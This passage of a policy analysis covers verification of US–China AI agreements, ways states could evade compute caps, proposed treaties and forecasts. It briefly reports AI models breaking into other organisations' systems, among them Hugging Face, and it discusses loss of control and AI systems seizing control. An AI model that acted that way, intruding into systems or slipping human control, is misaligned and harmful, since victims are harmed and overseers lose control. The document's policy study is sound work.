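This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides at least 41% of the chip's capacity. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work under the operating conditions they observed, the worst case falls to 5.9%.

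If the same 6% margin applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide 10²⁴ operations in about two days, but hiding 10²⁶ would take more than six months. Power meters combined with re-running may therefore help to enforce a high cap, but they would be of little use for a low one.

Inspectors could also use "network taps" to monitor the data that passes between chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explains that the taps must intercept all or nearly all of the traffic to be effective. Another option is to restrict the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to the outside. A group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange the much larger updates that a big training run requires.

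### Tests and deployment

Some agreements might limit what a model can do, whatever the size of its training run. Inspectors could test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware could expose this by checking whether the weights in the test match those in use.

A good result is harder to interpret. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's answers, and no tester can anticipate every way the model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, says current tests can't certify that a system is safe. If a treaty relied on these tests, two governments could disagree about what the same result means.

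Deployment is even harder to monitor. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that a state that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it might be unable to prove that no copies remained. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes the size of these files as an advantage in guarding against theft, but size is much less of an obstacle to an owner who wants to keep a copy. A ban on training a model would therefore be easier to check than a ban on using it afterwards.

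### What works now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical readiness of 20 methods. The table combines some of these ratings with the human sources that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends.

| Readiness | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections | They take many people, and the host must grant access |
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records | They leave out private and military sites |
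| Usable now | Whistleblowers and staff interviews | A state can threaten its own citizens |
| Needs some engineering | Chip registry | It may miss chips sold before it began |
| Needs some engineering | Location checks | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Needs years of research | Chips that count or log their own operations | The owner has physical access and may tamper with them |
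| Needs years of research | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Nobody has a secure and efficient method |
| Speculative | Chips that start large runs only when several governments approve | No prototype exists |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

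Building reliable monitoring into chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Some devices could arrive sooner because engineers could add them to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that one type, a secure processor that monitors the chip beside it, could be ready in under two years. Software that identifies AI training from power use and network activity has reached 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it.

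Until better technology is ready, governments can rely on physical inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes initially giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would be fairly easy to check but extremely expensive, like the ban on all motor vehicles that Coe and Vaynman considered.

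Whistleblowers need no new technology, but they may take a long time to come forward. The defector who revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme did so about 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

### Protecting the secrets nearby

Inspecting a data centre could reveal a company's training methods, its customers' data, military work and the model weights. The weights are probably the most sensitive, because a rival that copied them would have a finished product it could use at once, whereas a rival that learned how a missile works would still have to build one. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the transparency–security trade-off is severe because inspections could give the inspecting state a large and immediate gain.

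Several designs try to get around this. "Confidential computing" runs a program in a sealed part of a chip and releases only the result. Companies already sell it for running AI models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that also lets outsiders confirm which model is running.

Checking training in this way is harder. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a spot check. During training, the developer records digital fingerprints of the model at regular intervals. The sealed hardware later loads the saved data from one interval, confirms that it matches the fingerprints, repeats the training steps, and checks whether the result is nearly the same. The inspector learns whether the check passed but doesn't see the weights.

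According to Ansari, confidential computing on AI chips can't yet cover jobs that run on many chips at once, such as frontier training. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the sealed areas of ordinary processors. A state would also have to trust whoever made the hardware, and China and the United States would each have good reason to suspect a chip made by the other.

Inspectors could re-run samples of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record could help confirm that the declared work took place, but it wouldn't reveal chips elsewhere.

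There are plausible designs for proving compliance without exposing model weights or military work, and some of their components already exist. Nobody has combined them into a system that could verify a full frontier training run by a state determined to cheat. Governments could exempt military sites to protect their secrets, but any exempt site large enough for a prohibited run would be an obvious place to cheat.

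### Scattered training

A developer can also avoid large data centres by spreading a training run across many small ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges compressed updates with the others over the internet. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents one such method, says that such training attacks the computing bottleneck "directly".

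In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how cheaply a developer could exceed various caps in this way, given up to two years. Each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the strictest reporting limit anyone has proposed, and an internet connection that many homes could match.

| Cap to exceed, in operations | Sites | Cost of hardware | Efficient training that would give an equally good model |
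|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Low caps are much more vulnerable to this method than high ones. Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ operations would cost very little, but at 10²⁶ the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model it could have matched with about a fifth of the computation in one place. The estimates for the higher caps are uncertain, because the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

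Rahman, Barnett and Scher all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI. Rahman replies that scattered training creates its own risks for a cheat, because it needs more chips in total, which makes a registry more useful, and more staff, any of whom might talk. He also recommends that states register sites by their chips' memory as well as their speed. This would raise the cost of exceeding 10²⁵ operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. He has little hope for internet monitoring, because a cheat could disguise the traffic as ordinary use.

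These replies work better against companies than against governments, and a treaty between the United States and China would have to work against governments. Rahman rates registries and whistleblowers as highly effective against private groups, but he rates none of his countermeasures as more than moderately effective against a state.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about 6. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how soon a developer could train an equally dangerous one with 10²⁴.

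| Yearly improvement | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times, Rahman's assumption under a treaty that restricts research | 11 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

Chips with built-in monitoring would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, by Ansari's figures. Even at the slowest current estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability would fall about 420-fold in that time. A cap designed around today's models could therefore be obsolete before the best tools for enforcing it were ready.

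Advocates of computing limits have two main replies. The first is that governments could lower the cap regularly, perhaps every few months. But a lower cap would also cover smaller sites, which are the hardest to check with satellites and power meters.

States could also restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared into a secret project. Restricting research might slow progress, but algorithms leave even less physical evidence than biological weapons do. A limit that inspectors can check fairly well would then depend on a limit on research, which they can't check as well. Research would also depend less on these people as AI systems took over more of it.

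### Promises about human control

The methods above work best on large physical things. Other limits give inspectors much less to look at.

| Limit | What outsiders could observe | How a state might cheat | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Chips, buildings, electricity use, staff | Hidden sites, false logs, scattered training | Weights, training methods, military work |
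| Tests before release | The model's answers and a fingerprint of its weights | Test one model and use another | Weights, and knowledge useful for making weapons |
| Human approval of each attack by a weapon | The weapon and perhaps its radio link | Change the software after the inspection | Targeting methods and weaknesses to jamming |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Public doctrine and perhaps exercises | Secretly change software or procedures | Warning systems, command links, launch procedures |

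Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring the pattern of neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to show that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that both sides can confirm, and they see no equivalent for AI.

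Limits on AI are especially hard to check in the launch decision. Suppose Chinese inspectors examined the American launch system and found that it required a human order. The United States could install different software the next day. It could also give an officer ten seconds to approve whatever the computer recommended and claim that a person was still in control. No nuclear power is likely to allow such an inspection anyway, because it would reveal how orders reach its missiles, which could help an enemy block those orders in a war.

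It would also be hard to confine inspectors to the nuclear part of the system. Fujimoto and Benz note that the US military plans to connect its nuclear command networks to a wider system in which AI helps sort information for commanders. To learn what a president would see during a crisis, inspectors might have to examine much of the country's conventional command system too.

The United States and China have made a promise about nuclear launch that neither can verify, but they have no agreement on training runs, which they could at least partly monitor. If states mainly limited what they can check, a training cap should have come first. What each state would give up explains this better. A leader gives up little by making the launch promise, even if the rival's promise turns out to be false. A government that caps its training runs could lose its lead to a rival that cheats, so it has much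 more reason to insist on inspections.

Verification would start to matter for the launch promise if one side saw an advantage in automation. Its rival would then probably have to rely on spies and defectors to find out whether that side had automated its launches.

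## Which frontier AI risks could attract binding agreements?

Some AI risks are much more likely than others to attract a binding agreement. The table compares six risks, and its last column gives a rough forecast of the chance that an agreement aimed at each risk will legally bind both the United States and China by the end of 2035.

| Risk | Possible loss | What states give up | Checking | Who must join | Do governments accept the danger? | Forecast |
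|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help for private makers of biological weapons | Possibly catastrophic, and shared if the disease spreads | Some openly released models | Partial | Countries with leading AI developers or DNA suppliers | Mostly | 20% |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Catastrophic and shared | Almost nothing today | Almost impossible | Nine nuclear powers, above all three | Yes | 15% |
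| Loss of control over advanced AI | The largest, and shared by everyone | Possibly the lead in AI | Partial, and getting harder | The US and China, then everyone else | In words, but they dispute the odds | 15% |
| AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Usually bounded, and mostly the victim's | A means of spying and a weapon | Hard | Dozens of states | Yes | 5% |
| Autonomous weapons | Usually bounded, and mostly the victim's | A useful weapon | Hard | The main military powers | They disagree | 5% |
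| Mass manipulation | Usually bounded, and mostly the victim's | Propaganda and political control | Almost impossible | Every large state | No | 2% |

The forecasts overlap, because one agreement could cover several risks. They also don't assume a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Congress approved SALT I by joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities.

### Biological weapons and nuclear launch

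An agreement to prevent AI from helping private actors build biological weapons would mainly restrain people no government wants to have such weapons. A contagious agent could spread to any country, so all countries share the risk. The agreement might require developers to remove dangerous material from training data, test models before release, and withhold the weights of any that failed.

Withholding model weights would be harder for China, whose companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. A user can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Some experts took a 2026 speech by Xi as a sign that China might restrict such releases if security problems arose, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The United States has hesitated too, exempting Chinese open models from its release rules after American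 technology companies objected to action against them.

The US and Chinese governments have both shown some interest. In late August 2026, Bessent previewed an agenda for talks with China that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

Binding rules also have a precedent in a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that required every state to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council adopted it soon after Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. A similar resolution on AI models would need nine votes and no veto, and it would bind every country at once. It would not require states to open their defence laboratories, a demand that helped defeat the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. These advantages put this risk at the top of the table, although it could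 cause less harm than loss of control.

The forecast for a binding agreement on nuclear launch is lower because a treaty would add little. The Biden–Xi sentence was the most significant result of the early US–China talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The two governments could quickly make it legally binding if they wanted to, but neither is known to be planning automated launches, and neither could check the other's compliance. The odds would rise most if a false warning from an AI system nearly started a war.

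### Cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and manipulation

Cyberattacks are a likely source of the first AI disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

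An attack might also harm the state that launches it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an argument that an attack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects. But a state can choose targets whose loss would barely affect it, and armed forces want access to a rival's power grid in case of war. It is also hard to prove who carried out an attack.

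Governments find it easier to agree on measures against criminals than on limits to their own conduct. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy points to the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime, which states negotiated despite their other disputes. Before the September 2026 talks, the United States reportedly proposed that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither the convention nor the proposal would stop a government from carrying out cyberattacks itself.

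The prospects for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons depend on which countries have to join. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban before 2031, though the same page lists an 80% chance that small killer drones ("slaughterbots") will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. A treaty among willing states, like the one on mines, is much more likely, perhaps 40% by 2035.

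Mass manipulation, such as using AI to flood a country with persuasive falsehoods, is the risk least likely to attract a binding agreement. Governments disagree about what counts as manipulation, and some use it themselves. Outsiders could rarely prove that a state was behind a campaign. The Council of Europe's AI convention already covers part of this risk by requiring its members to protect elections from AI, but China hasn't joined.

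American policy on manipulation gives some support to the claim that the size of the potential harm matters. The Trump administration narrowed its international work on AI safety and standards to cybersecurity and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), leaving out bias and misinformation. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that officials recognise that catastrophic harm might occur in the two areas that were kept. The size of the harm may not be the only reason for the choice, because many of Trump's supporters regard rules on misinformation as censorship.

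### What the July break-ins changed

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Yang (2026) compares AI risk to a disease in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. The comparison suits loss of control because a runaway system might spread beyond the country that built it.

American and Chinese experts were discussing the subject before any serious incident. *Ahead of Beijing* reports that a team from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found common ground in talks in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. A newspaper profile of Bessent that month described a standing effort within the administration to monitor risks from "runaway systems to catastrophic misuse".

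In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had broken into other organisations' systems. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but neither adopted a formal pause.

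Concern about catastrophe then put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Chinese state television set two conditions for talks. The two countries had to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States had to show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

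Before the summit, the Center for American Progress suggested five results that the talks could produce.

| Proposed result | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
| A definition of a genuine security threat | None announced |
| A working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue on risks and benefits |
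| A promise to publish research on alignment and control | None announced |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Separate statements, with only the Chinese one mentioning human control |

The break-ins seem to have helped produce a way to talk about the next incident, but not a limit on building more capable models. Even their effect on the talks is hard to isolate, because AI was already on the agenda in May, when Bessent announced plans for a safety protocol. The Cuban missile crisis had a similar effect on the hotline, which the United States had already proposed.

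Each government may also have concluded that the other side is the problem. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders are confident they can control their own companies and worry more that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from investors. That would give China more reason to want limits on American developers than to accept limits on its own.

### A disputed danger and a large prize

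Estimates of the danger from advanced AI vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite two from 2023, in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10–25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave lower figures when asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

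| Speed of AI progress to 2030 | Chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures include deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, so the panel's estimate for loss of control alone must be lower still.

A government can accept that the danger is real and still decide to race. Suppose its rival holds back, and the government thinks that racing alone would turn slow progress into rapid progress. By the panel's figures for 2050, racing would then add four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and would seem worthwhile unless the catastrophe was more than 25 times as bad as winning was good. If racing added 20 percentage points, the threshold would be five times.

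*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is right if each government thinks that even the winner of an AI race would probably lose control of the technology, in which case the game is Harmony. Otherwise, the states may be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Some officials also fear losing the race almost as much as they fear a disaster. *MAD problem* quotes Bessent telling the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this attitude makes teams cut corners on safety.

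### Two proposed treaties

Advocates of a treaty disagree about how much computation in a model's training should trigger regulation. The proposed thresholds in a review by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Two of the most detailed proposals also differ on whether governments should stop now or agree to stop later.

| | MIRI's agreement | Conditional AI safety treaty |
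|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | The treaty itself, as soon as it takes effect | A finding that a model's risks are unacceptable |
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that makes AI more capable | Any training above a set threshold, which needs audits and may have to stop |
| Who decides | A council led by the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
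| Who must join | The United States and China first, with the aim of including every country | The United States and China, with others expected to follow |
| How long limits last | Possibly decades | As long as the risk remains unacceptable |

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to make it safe. They would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and could use only methods that inspectors recognised. People could keep using existing models.

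Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

The agreement is meant to cover the whole world because a narrower one would buy little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

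Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose the conditional treaty. Auditors would examine each model above the threshold and how its developer guards against theft and manages risk. If they found the risk unacceptable, the safety institutes could order a pause. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* adds that the existing network of institutes leaves out China and must include it. It also argues that governments could control computing power on equal terms, instead of the current US restrictions on China. That would give China a reason to sign, but the United States would lose a source of leverage.

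The Geneva Centre's director, Thomas Greminger, points to a lighter option, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. States would agree on common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint response plans. The compact would be easier to accept than either treaty, but it might well remain a political commitment.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding limits as concern grows. They expect that once leaders understand the danger, they will act, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in other fields. This is probably too optimistic, since governments accepted some risk of nuclear war for decades and may not believe the 10% estimate.

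Scher and colleagues argue that states shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous and acting afterwards is much harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every copy in use as well as new training.

Others think a pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if a very cautious developer tried it. But early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. Scher and colleagues think there would be no second chance if the first system powerful enough to seize control had the wrong goals.

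The agreement also leaves the chips in place, so a state that withdrew could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues would keep both because destroying them would deprive people of too much useful AI, and rely instead on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

That threat is credible against a small country but much weaker between the two leading members, the United States and China. If either caught the other cheating, it could resume its own training or impose sanctions, but it would be very unlikely to attack another nuclear power. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can fail when conflict is too destructive to threaten. A US–China halt would therefore depend on both governments continuing to believe that winning the race would be a disaster.

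The conditional treaty requires less at the start but depends heavily on tests. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti thinks a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts with such a task. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, would instead require developers to show that a model is safe.

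The effect of the conditional treaty depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. A dangerous model may get through if the institutes have to prove danger. Requiring developers to prove safety may instead block nearly every frontier model, because nobody can yet give that proof, and the treaty would then become a halt like the one MIRI proposes.

Supporters reply that a fair rule is easier to accept if states agree on a trigger before they know whose model will reach it first, but the leading state can usually guess. A government would also have to comply just when its most capable model seemed most valuable, on the advice of an institute that included its rival. The United States has rejected "centralized control" of AI, while China has backed multilateral oversight. Two years earlier, their positions were reversed, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground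 for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, according to Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist quoted in *MAD problem*. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and don't want a deal that keeps China in second place. Some suspect that requests for safety data are a way to steal secrets. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that a third proposal, *A Narrow Path*, is likely to struggle in China because it rests on a misunderstanding of how a one-party state works.

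Something like the conditional treaty is more likely than a long halt, because governments can sign it without stopping anything immediately. Of the 15% chance forecast for a binding agreement on loss of control, a halt on the scale MIRI wants accounts for perhaps three percentage points.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus think a US–China AI treaty is possible but unlikely. In July 2025, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 19% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and a 30% chance by 2035. By October 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, those figures had fallen to 16% and 25%. A separate question about whether the two countries would sign such a treaty showed 26% and 40%. States often sign treaties they never ratify, which may explain some of the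 gap.

Restrictions by a single government look much more likely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit a model's first release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two already released Anthropic models. So governments may be quite willing to restrain their own companies but much less willing to promise a rival that they will.

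Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected the world's AI rules to have little coherence in 2035. Respondents most often said that a broad binding agreement would most likely start with a US–China deal. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make the rules more coherent, while 9% expected it to make little difference. Most respondents lived in North America, and foreign policy specialists outnumbered AI researchers.

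All these forecasts came before the July break-ins. A later panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would cause a delay of a year or more in developing AI that can outdo top human experts, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. That estimate covers slowing of any kind, including voluntary steps by companies, so a binding treaty that caused such a delay must be less likely.

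The 15% forecast for loss of control combines the chances of a treaty with and without a major AI-driven harm event. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply about a 30% chance of such an event by 2035. If a treaty has a 30% chance after an event and a 9% chance without one, its overall chance is just over 15%. The 30% chance of a treaty after an event may be too high, since only one of the six nuclear scares since 1961 clearly hastened an agreement. However, an event that kills people may move leaders more than a near miss does.

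### Where the explanations disagree

The next few years could test the size-of-harm claim better than the past has, because rival explanations predict that different agreements will come first.

| Explanation | Binding agreement it predicts first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared harm | Loss of control or nuclear launch | Major powers ban autonomous weapons but leave frontier AI free |
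| Value of what states give up | Nuclear launch or private biological weapons | The leading country accepts a costly cap on training |
| Ease of checking | Large training runs | A binding promise on nuclear launch without inspections |
| Stigma | Weapons that choose people as targets | An atrocity by such weapons changes no major power's position |
| Advantage of strong states | Rules that keep dangerous models from weaker states and private groups | The United States accepts limits that cost it more than they cost China |

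The most useful comparison is between AI control of nuclear launch and loss of human control over AI. Both could be catastrophic for everyone, but states would give up far more by limiting AI training than by keeping AI out of launch decisions. If governments bind themselves only on nuclear launch, the size of the harm can't explain the difference. If they also accept a training limit that requires a major sacrifice, fear of catastrophe will have outweighed a very large potential gain.

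An accident would be another test of the claim, because it could change what leaders fear without making AI less useful or easier to inspect. If binding limits followed quickly, even though the leading country still had much to gain from racing, the claim would look much stronger. The July break-ins were a weak test because they did little damage.

The gap between the United States and China also affects the prospects for an agreement. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because both sides can reach the technology at about the same time and keep the balance of power. Rough equality also helped make SALT I possible, and Zhao's account suggests that China would be more comfortable with a deal between equals. But Bessent credited the talks to America's lead. If China caught up and talks then advanced, that would support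 the Lawfare argument, but if the United States lost interest instead, its earlier willingness to talk would look more like an attempt to protect its lead.
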